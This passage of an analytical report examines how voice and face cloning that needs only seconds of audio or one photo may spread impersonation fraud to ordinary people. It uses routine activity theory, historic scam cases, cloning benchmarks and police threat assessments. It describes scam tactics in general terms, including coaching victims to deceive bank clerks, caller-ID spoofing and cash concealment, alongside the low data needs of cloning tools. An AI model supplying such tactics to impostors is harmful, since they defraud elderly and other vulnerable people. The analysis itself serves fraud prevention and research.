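# Forecasting who AI impersonation will target as voice and face cloning needs less data

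## Impersonation fraud and routine activity theory

Impersonation fraud is getting money or information from people by posing as someone they trust, such as a relative, lover, employer or official. For most of its history, impostors needed a good story and some acting talent. Now they can also use voice cloning, which takes a recording of a person and produces new speech in that person's voice, and face cloning, which does the same for a person's appearance on video. Older systems needed hours of recordings, while current ones need a few seconds of speech or one photograph. The amount of recorded speech or imagery needed to make a usable copy is called the data requirement. As it falls, impostors can copy people with almost no public recordings or images, not just politicians and film stars.

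A stranger could download a short video that a student posted from a birthday party, clone the student's voice, find a grandparent's phone number and call in a panic about a wrecked car and a night in jail. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer complaints, warns of this sequence. The caller wrongs two people. The student is the copied person, who loses no money and may never hear of the call. The grandparent, who believes the voice and pays, is the deceived person, and may have no recording online. A lower data requirement directly changes the student's position, because a short clip used to be useless to an impostor. Its effect on the grandparent is harder to determine, because strangers were making these calls long before they could clone voices.

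### Three scams before cloning

The older version of the call is the grandparent scam, or distress scam. The FTC (2018) reconstructed the method from that year's complaints. The caller sobbed, or claimed to have broken their nose in a car accident, to explain why the voice sounded wrong. Some callers had picked up family details from social media. Others waited for the person to ask something like "Steve, is that you?" and claimed to be Steve. The caller then claimed there was an emergency. About half of the people who reported paying in cash described a story about jail or other legal trouble, and about a third of those reports also mentioned a car accident. The caller pleaded for secrecy and told the person to divide the bills among envelopes, hide the envelopes between the pages of a magazine, and send the magazine by courier.

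Among people who complained, this scam hit older people hardest. People aged 70 and over who sent cash reported a median loss of $9,000, compared with about $2,000 for people of all ages who paid a fake relative or friend, and $462 for fraud of every kind. In about 70% of the older group's reports, the caller pretended to be a grandchild, usually a grandson. The number of grandparents who hung up can't be determined from complaints.

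Japan has a longer record of the same fraud, known there as *ore ore sagi*, the "it's me, it's me" scam. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Special fraud*, dates its rise to the summer of 2003. Police counted 6,504 cases that year, of which 4,319 succeeded, with losses of about 4.3 billion yen (about $40 million at the time), according to The Japan Times' *'It's me' phone scam successful two out of three calls* (2004). Most victims were elderly and female. The headline's success rate is surely too high, because few people who hang up within seconds report the call to the police. Besides the callers, the Ministry describes four other roles: leaders, receivers who collect cash at the door, drawers who empty the bank accounts, and a logistics crew that procures phones, accounts and a hideout.

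The caller's voice did not have to be very good, on the evidence of a case in Japan Post Bank's *オレオレ詐欺（振込型）の犯罪事例*, a set of example cases. A man called a woman in her fifties, claiming to be her son and saying that he had lost his mobile phone and had a new number. He sounded wrong to her, and she checked. He assured her that this was not an "it's me" scam, and she reasoned that a criminal would never mention the scam himself. The next day he said he needed money to repay a debt, and she sent 980,000 yen from a cash machine. *It's Me Again*, an article on Nippon.com, describes interviews with 334 past victims, published when cases reached a ten-year high in 2018. Almost all had known that such scams existed, but around 90% said that the voice had been too much like their son's or grandson's for them to see through it.

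Those calls came before cheap cloning tools reached the public, so ordinary callers passed for the people they impersonated without cloning, helped by the victims' panic and the phone line. The interviews covered only people who had fallen for the scam, leaving out those who noticed a wrong voice and hung up, on whom a better voice might have worked. AARP, the American organisation for older people, quotes a father named Schildhorn, who testified that a caller had "the exact cadence" of his son's speech. He may well have heard a clone, but Japanese parents gave much the same testimony about human impostors, so a victim's certainty about the voice cannot establish that anyone cloned it.

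Romance scams unfold more slowly. Monica Whitty's *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* drew on posts from a victims' support group, interviews with victims and an interview with a British organised-crime officer, and divided the scam into five stages. The criminal creates an attractive profile, then grooms the victim with constant affectionate contact over weeks or months. Requests for money follow, often small at first. Some criminals then exploit the victim sexually over a webcam. In the last stage, the victim discovers that the relationship never existed. For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (2013), Whitty interviewed twenty people and proposed that a "near-win" effect helps explain why victims stay in. Like a gambler who keeps almost winning, the victim always seems to be one payment away from the promised meeting. Twenty interviews are too few to estimate how many people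 fall victim. In a 2018 survey, Whitty found that victims tended to be middle-aged, well-educated women.

Romance scammers typically stole photographs of models or army officers and attached an invented name and life. The target didn't know the person in the pictures, so the scammer didn't have to imitate a familiar voice or manner. Fabricated personas, which copy no real person known to the target, were therefore the normal case in romance fraud well before software could generate faces.

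CEO fraud, which the FBI counts as part of business email compromise, exploits an executive's authority and typically targets employees who can make payments. The offender studies a company's website and staff profiles to learn who runs it and who can release payments. The offender then emails the finance department from an address that resembles the chief executive's, or from the executive's own account after breaking into it. The email describes a confidential deal, supplies new bank details and asks for payment that day. Ubiquiti Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, disclosed in 2015 that a fraud of this type had led it to transfer $46.7 million to overseas accounts, of which it recovered a part. The offender impersonates an executive and deceives an employee, but the company bears the loss.

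### Cohen and Felson's explanation of crime

These patterns of who gets hit seem to reflect opportunity. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson, sociologists at the University of Illinois, set out a theory of criminal opportunity in 1979 in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*. They wanted to explain why the reported robbery rate more than tripled between 1960 and 1975, even though American cities grew better off during the 1960s, as more people finished school, unemployment fell, and fewer families lived in poverty. If deprivation causes crime, these improvements should have reduced it.

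Cohen and Felson argued that crime can rise without a rise in the number of criminals. A predatory crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. They took the supply of motivated offenders as given and asked how everyday routines create the other two conditions, hence the name routine activity theory. Besides police officers, neighbours, doormen and housewives at home can act as guardians, often without knowing it.

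Their evidence concerned homes and goods. The share of households in which census interviewers found nobody in at eight in the morning rose by almost half between 1960 and 1971, as more women took jobs or went to college and more people lived alone. Meanwhile the things in those empty homes became easier to carry. The lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. Cohen and Felson then built a yearly index for 1947 to 1974. They added the number of married women in the labour force to the number of households without a married couple, and divided by all households. The index rose and fell with the rates of homicide, rape, assault, robbery and burglary, even after they allowed for unemployment and for the number of young people. Twenty-eight yearly observations leave plenty of room for some other cause that was climbing over the same decades. Still,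 Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a paper for Britain's Home Office, stood by the explanation two decades later and reported that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale. (Felson was hardly a neutral judge.)

Felson and Clarke judge how suitable a target is by four criteria, all from the offender's point of view. Value is how much the offender wants the target, which can differ from its price. For example, thieves take a current pop hit and leave a Beethoven recording at the same price. Inertia is the target's weight, or anything else that makes it hard to carry off. Visibility is its exposure to offenders, as when somebody flashes cash in public. Access is how easily offenders can get to it, as with goods near a shop door.

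Felson and Clarke also prefer the word "target" to "victim", because the victim may be nowhere near the crime. The owner of a television is usually out when a burglar takes it. The student in the opening case is also absent, both when the stranger downloads the clip and when the phone rings. The fraud can be treated as two linked thefts, much as Felson and Clarke describe a burglary leading to credit card fraud. The offender first takes a voice and then uses it to take money, and the voice and the money each have their own suitability as targets.

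| Test | The student's voice | The grandparent's money |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Worth something only if it will move a person who can pay | Savings that the grandparent can reach today and would spend on this caller |
| Inertia | The data requirement: how much speech a copy needs | Whatever slows payment: transfer limits, a bank clerk's questions, the bulk of cash |
| Visibility | Whether strangers can come across the clip | Whether strangers can learn that this person exists, has money and has a grandchild |
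| Access | Whether they can download it | Whether they have a working number and the grandparent picks up |

Offenders choose targets by these tests, and they also try to make targets more suitable. In another of Japan Post Bank's cases, a woman in her sixties went to a counter to send four million yen, supposedly as compensation to a woman whom her son had made pregnant. The caller had coached her to tell the clerk that she was paying for a car and that the account belonged to a friend of her son's. This gave her an answer to the clerk's question, which was both a source of inertia and a form of guardianship. Offenders can also improve their access to a target. The US Postal Service (USPS) says scammers often "spoof" their number so that the grandchild's real name appears on the grandparent's screen. Spoofing is separate from cloning and needs no recording.

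### Crime without a shared place

Unlike burglars and muggers, a fraudster on the phone does not have to be where the target is. In *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'* (2005; included in David Wall's 2017 collection *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace*), Majid Yar asked how much of routine activity theory still applies when offenders and targets are in different places. He summarized what other scholars considered new about the internet, namely that distance no longer protects anyone, that one person can reach thousands at once, and that offenders can swap their identity for another.

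*Environmental Criminology and cybercrime* (Miró-Llinares and Moneva, 2020) reduces Yar's doubts about applying the theory online to two. The first is that virtual places come and go and have no distances between them, so it means little to say that a target is near an offender. The second is that online activity has no regular schedule like the working day, which left American homes empty at predictable times. Yar concluded that the theory's core concepts apply online to a significant degree, but that the theory cannot simply be transferred wholesale.

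Others thought he had conceded too much. Bradford Reyns and colleagues replied in 2011 that a network of devices lets offender and target meet even when they act at different times. Miró-Llinares had argued that this makes meetings more likely, since an online action can keep taking effect after the offender has left. A phishing email, for example, can deceive the recipient whenever they open it.

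The cloned call partly fits each account. The clip stays online, as Reyns and Miró-Llinares describe, so the student can post it in May and a stranger can find it in October. But the call is live, so the caller and grandparent are connected at the same time, though not in the same place, and a guardian can still be present. Malwarebytes' *'Car crash victim' calls mother for help and $15K bail money*, a security company's account of a mother who heard what she took for her child's voice, credits her grandson's second opinion. The 1979 theory therefore applies more fully to phone fraud than to most crime on the internet. *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* (Leukfeldt and Yar, 2016) found mixed results on whether the theory identifies actual victims.

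### Where cloning enters

In these terms, voices have less inertia when cloning needs less data. The student's clip becomes easier to clone, just as televisions became easier to steal when their parts got lighter. Many voices that were always visible and accessible, in holiday videos and class presentations, also become easy enough to clone. This is a large change in one part of the copied person's suitability as a target.

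Voice cloning from less data directly changes very little about the person being defrauded. A grandparent has the same savings and phone number as before, and the caller still has to find that number. Jennifer Pitt, a fraud analyst quoted by AARP, describes separate sources for the two ingredients, with voices coming from social media clips and contacts from data breaches.

Voice cloning requires research that the older scam did not. In the older scam, the caller could dial any list of numbers and wait for someone to ask "Steve, is that you?", which supplied the name to use. A caller with a clone must know before dialling whose voice to use and which number belongs to someone who loves that person. Cloning supplies the voice, but finding the matching number depends on leaked contact lists, public information about family ties, and how easily software can combine them.

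Cloning could still raise the number of people deceived. Felson and Clarke observe that a shop where stealing is easy increases theft both by tempting more people to steal and by making each thief more efficient. Cloning could do the same for fraud. It opens the work to people who could never have acted the part, including those who speak the language badly. It also lets callers pose as people who sound nothing like them. The FTC's complaints featured far more grandsons than granddaughters, which may only reflect who was making the calls, and with software any caller can pose as a granddaughter. Cloning also makes it harder for victims to notice that a caller doesn't sound like the person they know, which callers using the old method had to explain away. How much this adds depends on how many calls used to fail because of the voice, and we can't tell that from the Japanese interviews because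 they covered only successful frauds.

### Four quantities

A forecast that "ordinary people" will become the targets of cloning could be about the people whose voices and faces offenders copy, or about the people who believe the copies. It could also be about how many people are deceived or how much money they lose, and one can rise while the other falls. In Japan in 2018, the number of "it's me" cases rose by 7.5% while total losses fell. The two measures differ far more between types of fraud. Ubiquiti's employees sent away $46.7 million in a single fraud, more than the $41 million lost by all the Americans who reported losses to fake relatives and friends in the year to October 2018. The typical victim in those figures is still a grandparent, because the company counts as only one case.

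A forecast therefore has to distinguish who is copied, who is deceived, how many people are deceived, and how much is lost. The amount of data needed for cloning directly affects who is copied. It affects the other three only through offenders' choices about whom to call and any guardians that stand in the way.

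## How little speech or imagery a copy now needs

Ten years ago, copying a voice took either the speaker's cooperation or a large archive of recordings. Google's researchers trained the English voice in *WaveNet* (2016), an early neural speech generator, on 24.6 hours of speech by one professional. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) put the usual requirement for a single-speaker model at about 20 hours. A model that covered 108 speakers needed only about 20 minutes from each, because much of what it had to learn, such as how spelling maps to sound, is the same for everyone.

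### How one-shot cloning works

One-shot cloning takes that sharing much further. It copies a voice from a single short sample without retraining the model. (Papers on speech usually say "zero-shot", since the model gets no training on the new person.)

Arık and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained a speech model on 2,484 speakers and compared two ways of getting it to copy a new voice. Fine-tuning continued the training on recordings of that voice, which took up to five minutes and could change all 25 million of the model's internal numbers. In speaker encoding, a separate network turned the recordings into a list of 512 numbers within seconds, and the speech model used the list as an extra input without being changed itself. Fine-tuning gave slightly better copies. Commercial services still offer both methods.

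A few months later, Google researchers cut the speech needed to copy a voice to about five seconds. In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a speaker encoder only to tell people apart. They used 36 million short voice-search recordings from 18,000 Americans, and trained it until two clips of the same person produced similar lists of 256 numbers. A synthesiser then learned to turn such a list and a text into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each frequency over time, and a vocoder turned the chart into sound. To copy a stranger, the researchers ran one clip through the encoder and gave the synthesiser the resulting list and any sentence they chose.

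A short clip is enough because the encoder has already been trained on thousands of voices and only has to place the new one among them. Listeners rated how much the copies sounded like the real speaker at 2.23 out of 5 with an encoder trained on 1,200 speakers and 3.03 with one trained on 18,000, though the encoder trained on fewer speakers was also a simpler network.

In January 2023 Microsoft introduced VALL-E, which copies a voice directly from a sample (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*). A codec, a program that compresses audio, describes the sound 75 times a second with eight codes each time, so a three-second sample becomes 1,800 codes. From 60,000 hours of audiobooks by about 7,000 readers, VALL-E learned to predict which codes come next, much as a chatbot predicts text. To copy someone, it takes the sample's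 codes, a transcript of the sample and the new text, and continues the sequence of codes. People rarely change voice halfway through a recording, so the most likely continuation is more speech in the same voice. The new speech also keeps the room's echo and the speaker's mood.

*VALL-E 2* (2024) describes Microsoft's successor to VALL-E as the first one-shot system on a par with human speech. Qwen3-TTS, which Alibaba's Qwen team released for anyone to download in January 2026, also needs three seconds of a person's speech. According to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), it was trained on more than 5 million hours of speech in ten languages, over eighty times as much as VALL-E. Despite that growth in training data, the sample needed from the person being copied hasn't changed in three years. It probably won't get much shorter, and a shorter one would hardly matter, since most voicemail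 greetings last longer than three seconds.

### Hours, minutes, seconds

Companies that offer cloning tend to ask for more data than laboratories do. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes Voice Engine, a tool that worked from a single 15-second sample. OpenAI showed it only to selected partners. Doctors at one partner institution used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, taking the sample from a video for a school project. The student in the opening case had posted the same sort of clip.

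ElevenLabs, a leading commercial service, sells two versions of voice cloning (*Voice cloning*). The instant version can work from less than two minutes of audio. For the professional version, ElevenLabs fine-tunes its model and recommends about 30 minutes. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) found in *Alania-2* that their Turkish system for telephone assistants copied voices best from 20 to 30 seconds of audio, and that about two minutes of extra training on the new voice made the copy much closer.

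| Date | System | Speech needed from the copied person |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | *WaveNet*, Google | 24.6 hours |
| 2017 | Model of 108 speakers, as reported by Arık and colleagues | About 20 minutes |
| June 2018 | Speaker encoder by Jia and colleagues, Google | About 5 seconds |
| January 2023 | VALL-E by Wang and colleagues, Microsoft | 3 seconds |
| March 2024 | Voice Engine, OpenAI | 15 seconds |
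| January 2026 | Qwen3-TTS, open model | 3 seconds |
| 2026 | ElevenLabs, commercial | Under 2 minutes (instant), about 30 minutes (fine-tuned) |
| November 2026 | Alania-2 by Saygili and colleagues, commercial | Best at 20 to 30 seconds |

The longer samples after 2023 reflect what companies recommend to customers, not a decline in the technology. A laboratory can make a copy from three seconds of speech, but a company suggests two minutes because its customers would complain about a poor copy. Someone planning a one-minute call to a frightened relative would presumably accept a poorer copy than an audiobook publisher would.

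### How researchers measure likeness

Researchers judge a copy by machine and by ear. For the machine score, a network that recognises speakers turns a real clip and a copy into two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, known as speaker embeddings. The score is their cosine similarity, as in *PilotTTS* (2026), a report on a recent cloning system:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

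The speaker similarity score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. Even two genuine recordings of the same voice score below 1. Wang and colleagues found an average of 0.754 for pairs of genuine recordings by the same audiobook reader, 0.580 for VALL-E's copies and 0.337 for the best earlier one-shot system.

Likeness scores from different papers are hard to compare, because each depends on the recogniser and the test recordings. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) uses three recognisers and compares each copy with the average of four clips of the speaker, since a single clip is an unreliable sample of a voice. Comparisons within one test are safer. On a standard English test in *FireRedTTS3* (2026), the free models F5-TTS and IndexTTS2 scored 67.0 and 70.6 out of 100, and the commercial system MiniMax-Speech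 scored 69.2. By this measure, paying for a system adds little likeness.

Listeners usually rate how alike two voices sound on a scale of 1 to 5. In Google's 2018 test, they gave 4.67 to two real clips of the same person, 2.25 to clips of two different people of the same gender, and 3.28 to cloned voices. Five years later, on the same collection of English accents, VALL-E's clones got 3.81 and real clips got 4.29. The gap had shrunk from about 1.4 points to about 0.5, although the two tests used different raters. The raters did not know the speakers' voices, whereas a grandparent answering the phone would know a grandchild's.

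Automatic scores and listeners' judgments can disagree badly. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) tested free cloning systems on several sorts of speech, including recordings of meetings. On the meetings, an older model, XTTS-v2, had the best combined automatic score, but listeners asked to pick the real clip out of a pair chose its copy only 6% of the time, compared with up to 36% for Qwen3-TTS (guessing would give 50%). These percentages are rough because there were only three listeners. None of the automatic measures tracked how emotional a copy sounded.

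### Where more speech stops helping

Several research groups have each tested one system on samples of different lengths. *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) reports listeners' ratings, and *RSE-TTS* (2026) reports automated scores for 30 speakers. The table lists both alongside the older results.

| Test | Measure | Likeness at each sample length |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2018 | Listeners, 1 to 5 | 1 s: 2.85; 2 s: 3.17; 3 s: 3.31; 5 s: 3.28; 10 s: 3.18 |
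| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Machine score | 3 s: 0.382; 5 s: 0.423; 10 s: 0.484 |
| *MambaVoiceCloning*, 2026 | Listeners, 1 to 5 | 2 s: 3.87; 4 s: 3.94; 6 s: 4.02; 8 s: 4.03 |
| *RSE-TTS*, 2026 | Machine score | 3 s: 0.378; 6 s: 0.448; 12 s: 0.518; 24 s: 0.569 |

The listeners' ratings leveled off at about three seconds in Google's system and six to eight in the newer one. The machine scores for VALL-E and RSE-TTS were still rising at the longest samples, though more and more slowly. In RSE-TTS, lengthening the sample from 3 to 6 seconds added 0.07, while lengthening it from 12 to 24 added 0.05.

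The systems' designs partly explain how much they gain from longer samples. Jia and colleagues attributed their system's early plateau to its encoder, which reduces a sample to a short list of numbers that can hold little extra detail. VALL-E keeps the whole sample, so it can presumably use more of it.

The measurements also have flaws. When Wang and colleagues compared two real clips instead of a real clip and a copy, the score still rose with length, from 0.546 at three seconds to 0.620 at ten. A good part of VALL-E's apparent improvement therefore comes from the recogniser doing better with longer clips. In the RSE-TTS test, one input always came from the full 24 seconds, which somewhat inflated the results for the shortest samples, so the true curve is probably steeper at the start.

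*When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* (2026) found that longer voice samples did not consistently improve the copies. Some speakers' copies got worse, and the paper concludes that a clean, natural recording matters more than a long one. But its long samples were often short clips joined together, with audible breaks in rhythm, so the result is weak evidence about a continuous 20-second recording.

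Having any sample matters far more than having a long one. When Wang and colleagues withheld the sample from the first stage of VALL-E, its score on audiobook voices dropped from 0.585 to 0.236, a much bigger change than any in the table. An impostor therefore gains the most from the first few seconds of a person's recorded speech.

Those few seconds of speech no longer have to be clean, either. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) tested its system on real samples with background noise, echo or unclear speech. The July 2026 system scored 76, 74 and 77 out of 100 on these, respectively, compared with 66, 63 and 71 for Qwen3-TTS, released six months earlier. This matters for people with few public recordings, who may appear only in party videos. But ElevenLabs warns that picking one speaker out of a recording becomes unreliable when people talk over each other.

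### What a few seconds leave out

A short sample captures timbre, the quality that lets a listener recognise someone from a word or two. It captures much less of the person's prosody, meaning where they tend to pause, which words they stress and how their pitch moves.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, tested how the length of a speech sample affects a voice copy, using samples of 30 seconds to 30 minutes from 37 Chinese and English speakers. The copies' timbre hardly changed over that range. Their speaking rate, emphasis and intonation came closer to the real person's until the sample reached about ten minutes, then levelled off. Listeners compared copies with real recordings of the same sentences and rated the prosody 3.5 out of 5 in both languages when the system had ten minutes of speech. An ordinary one-shot model given ten seconds scored 2.9 in Chinese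 and 3.1 in English.

Schildhorn, the father quoted by AARP, recognised his son's cadence, which a short sample captures poorly. If the caller did use a clone, either it was made from plenty of the son's speech or fear made the father hear a closer match than there was.

Distress is even harder to copy when the available clip is cheerful, such as one from a birthday party. VALL-E could reproduce anger when the sample was angry, but that doesn't help an impostor who has only cheerful speech. ElevenLabs acknowledges that an instant clone made from calm narration may sound different when expressing strong emotion. Listeners in Baroudi and colleagues' test noticed that the copies kept a steady pace where real people speed up and slow down, and that they lacked breathing and background sounds. Two of the three listeners also found the copies emotionally flat. But sobbing can hide a clone's mistakes,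 as it hid those of human impostors.

Accents have been another weak point. The 2018 encoder was trained only on North American speech, and it sometimes gave British speakers the wrong accent. VALL-E also did worse on accented speech than on audiobooks. None of these tests covered panicked speech, in which people may fall back on their childhood accent.

Newer systems have narrowed some of these gaps:

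- **Habits of speech.** The system by Chen and colleagues gets closer to a person's prosody without any retraining, but only if it has minutes of that person's speech. Prosody was still the main weakness of Qwen3-TTS in October 2026.
- **Emotion.** Qwen3-TTS lets the user steer the delivery with a written description, so the mood no longer has to come from the sample. Whether the result sounds like that particular person in distress is less clear.
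- **Languages.** *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026), from November, covers an open model that scored between 73 and 80 out of 100 for likeness in thirteen smaller languages, from Bulgarian to Malay.
- **Live conversation.** Qwen3-TTS produces its first sound 97 thousandths of a second after it gets the text. The model in *VoiceChat-TTS* (2026) generates speech faster than it takes to say it, on one professional graphics card. Speech synthesis alone no longer causes an awkward pause on the phone.

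Cloning a voice doesn't copy the person's memories, however long the sample is. An impersonator with a perfect copy of a grandson's voice still has to find out the family dog's name elsewhere, guess it, or keep the call too urgent for questions.

### Faces and live video

Face cloning also used to need much more data. At the end of 2017, a Reddit user became notorious for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. The software then had to learn each face from hundreds or thousands of video frames, which made private people much harder to copy than film stars.

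One-shot methods learn from videos of many people how faces move. Given a photograph of somebody new and a live video of an actor, the software tracks points on the actor's face, shifts the matching points in the photograph, and fills in whatever the photograph doesn't show, such as the inside of the mouth. In *DF-Captcha* (2022), Mirsky used a method of this kind to turn one photograph of a chief executive into live video at 35 frames a second. Microsoft's VASA-1 (2024) needs no actor because it animates the photograph from a recording of speech. Microsoft did not release VASA-1, but in the same year a free program, Deep-Live-Cam, let people replace their own face on a webcam with someone else's, using a single photograph.

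| Date | System | Imagery needed from the copied person | Live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | First popular face-swapping software | Hundreds to thousands of frames | No |
| August 2022 | Demonstration by Mirsky | One photograph | Yes |
| April 2024 | VASA-1, Microsoft | One photograph, plus recorded speech | Yes |
| 2024 | Deep-Live-Cam, free software | One photograph | Yes |

A frontal photograph doesn't show the side of the head, so Mirsky proposed that a suspicious person test the caller by asking them to turn around, press a finger to their nose, take off their glasses or drop an object. His live copy showed obvious faults when he tried such requests. He expected these weaknesses to last, because an attacker would have to train the software for every possible request. Video generators have since become much better at hands, profiles and moving objects, so results from 2022 are a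 poor guide to whether the same requests would expose an impersonator now.

To impersonate someone on a live video call, an offender needs both a picture of them and a few seconds of their speech. Many people have pictures online but no recordings of their voice.

### What it costs to run

Training a cloning model takes powerful hardware. Saygili and colleagues used about 210 hours on an H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, not counting the computing needed to generate the artificial speech that made up 90% of their training material. An impostor who downloads a finished model doesn't have to do any of this.

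Using a copy takes computing power, and *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates how much various kinds of AI-assisted crime would need. Puri, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, simulated a fully automated fraud call. One model transcribes up to ten seconds of what the other person says, a language model with 2 to 30 billion parameters (internal numbers set during training) writes a short reply, and a speech model reads it out, all within one or two seconds. He measured each step on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip several generations old, varied the assumptions at random, and then widened the resulting range tenfold at both ends.

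Puri estimated a range of computing power for each crime he studied, and one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, can deliver much of that range. Ten V100s would cover the upper estimate for every crime, and Puri put their price on eBay at "mere thousands of dollars".

The simulation doesn't fully test cloning, because its speech model, Meta's MMS-TTS, reads text aloud in a stock voice, and Puri did not account for fine-tuning a model on somebody's recordings. Cloning models are larger than MMS-TTS, but the free ones that Baroudi and colleagues tested have between 336 million and 1.7 billion parameters, fewer than the smallest language model in the simulation, so using one would probably not change the conclusion much. An offender who talks or types personally also doesn't need the language model, which accounts for most of the parameters.

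Newer software makes the estimate look cautious. ZONOS3-Mini clones voices in real time on a laptop or smartphone, so an impersonator could generate the voice on the same phone they call from.

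## The view that harm spreads to ordinary people

Offenders who need only a phone and a few seconds of speech can copy almost anybody, and one group of forecasters expects them to do so. These forecasters predict harm diffusion, the spread of a type of harm from its first victims to new groups, in this case from film stars and chief executives to students, parents and pensioners. The forecast covers both the people who are copied and the people who are deceived, but the evidence is not equally good for both.

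### Cheaper attacks, less choosy attackers

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest early version of the argument. It has 26 authors from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, who wrote it after a 2017 workshop in Oxford. It considers only technology that had at least been demonstrated or seemed plausible within five years.

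They argue that spear phishing is limited by labour. These fraudulent messages, each written for one person and often sent in the name of a friend or colleague, work better than bulk email. But somebody has to pick the recipient, find out whom they trust, and write something they would believe. Attackers save this skilled work for people who are worth the effort. Everybody else gets crude mass mailings, which are profitable despite tiny success rates because so many are sent.

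Brundage and colleagues expected AI to remove much of this labour. They call a system efficient if, after training, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if adding computing power or making copies lets it do the task many more times. Efficiency lets more people afford an attack, and scalability lets each attacker carry it out more often. Attacking people who were not worth the trouble before may then become worthwhile, and attackers could become "less discriminate in their choice of targets". They might not need to speak the target's language.

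Cohen and Felson took the supply of motivated offenders as given, but Brundage and colleagues had reasons to expect it to grow. Researchers often reproduce new AI methods within days or weeks, so the tools spread quickly. Automation also puts psychological distance between attackers and their victims, which may make attackers more willing to cause harm. For example, a caller who types a sentence for software to speak in a sobbing voice doesn't have to act out the distress.

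They also noted that most people can't mimic another person's voice convincingly but that speech software was learning to, and they saw no obvious reason why its output couldn't become indistinguishable from a real recording.

However, Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks to become more "finely targeted", because software could pick out people with certain properties, such as high net worth. In one of their scenarios, criminals estimate people's wealth and willingness to pay from their online behaviour. Both predictions could hold, since cheap labour lets an attacker call more people and also choose them better. But wider calling makes a grandparent with modest savings a more likely target, while better targeting makes them a less likely one, and the paper doesn't settle which effect would be stronger. That depends on what an offender can expect to earn from each call, which is the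 starting point for the rival view that copies go where the money is.

The labour argument also depends on cloning technology, which was still crude in 2018. Cloning from short clips has since improved enough to remove that obstacle. The forecast will hold in full only if software also makes it easy to match a voice to the phone number of someone close to the speaker.

### What police and regulators expect

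Among today's authorities, INTERPOL, the international police organisation, comes closest to the full forecast. Its *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) says that sellers on the dark web offer software that clones voices and faces from seconds of audio or video, so that criminals can impersonate celebrities or "associates of intended victims". INTERPOL says ten seconds of audio is enough. It has seen fake kidnappings increase over two years, and it expects fraud to grow significantly over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is easy to get and it is easy to start committing fraud.

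INTERPOL also reports that AI agents can now plan and carry out a whole fraud, starting with research on the victim, which would include the matching. However, the steps it lists include breaking into systems, selecting valuable data and calculating a ransom from financial records, which sound like extortion of companies, not calls to families. Some of INTERPOL's key figures also come from companies with a commercial interest. The ten-second figure is from Group-IB, a security company, and an estimate that AI makes fraud 4.5 times as profitable is from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments and was writing about cryptocurrency scams.

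Europol, the EU's police agency, published its *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) a month later. It agrees that AI lets gangs outside the EU tailor their stories and reach Europeans "at high speed and vast scale". Fraud centres already use voice bots to screen people before a human takes over the call. But Europol's examples of impersonation are bank helpdesks, police officers and executives, and a fake helpdesk needs only a plausible voice, not a particular person's. The report therefore supports the forecast that more ordinary people will be deceived, but it contains little about criminals cloning their voices or faces. Europol also describes autonomous AI as a threat that is still developing, while INTERPOL describes it as already here.

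Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime had been closer to the view of Brundage and colleagues. Reuters' *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats* (2025) summarised it as a warning that gangs could scale up faster and more cheaply and write in many languages. Fortune (2025) quoted a passage in which Europol expected voice cloning and live video deepfakes to enable "new forms of fraud, extortion, and identity theft".

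Consumer regulators have focused on families. The FTC issued the alert behind this report's opening case in March 2023, according to MPR News' *That panicky call from a relative?* (2023). The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* is more measured, listing cloning as something "some scammers" do, alongside the older trick of posing as the relative's lawyer, doctor or police officer. *AI versus AI in Financial Crimes & Detection* (Kurshan, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) says that generative AI has made grandparent scams and similar frauds "broadly applicable to the younger victims", but gives no figures for this.

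### How many people could an offender copy?

The core of the forecast is that a lower data requirement makes more people copyable, and some invented numbers help to show how this works. Call the amount of a person's speech that a stranger could find online their reachable speech, $R$, in seconds. Suppose that $R$ is log-normal across adults, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A few people have many hours online and a great many have almost nothing. Let the median be 5 seconds and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm 2.5, so that about two thirds of adults have between 0.4 and 61 seconds. If a usable copy needs $d$ seconds, the share of adults whom an offender could copy is

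$$P(R \ge d) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln d - \ln 5}{2.5}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. At 15 seconds, for example, the fraction in brackets is 1.10 divided by 2.5, or 0.44, and 33% of the curve lies above that.

These parameters are guesses. The last column of the table shows a variant, also invented, in which 60% of adults have no reachable speech and the other 40% have a median of one minute, with a log standard deviation of 2.

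| Speech needed for a copy | Copyable adults, if everyone has at least a little speech online | Copyable adults, if 60% have none |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 1 minute | 16% | 20% |
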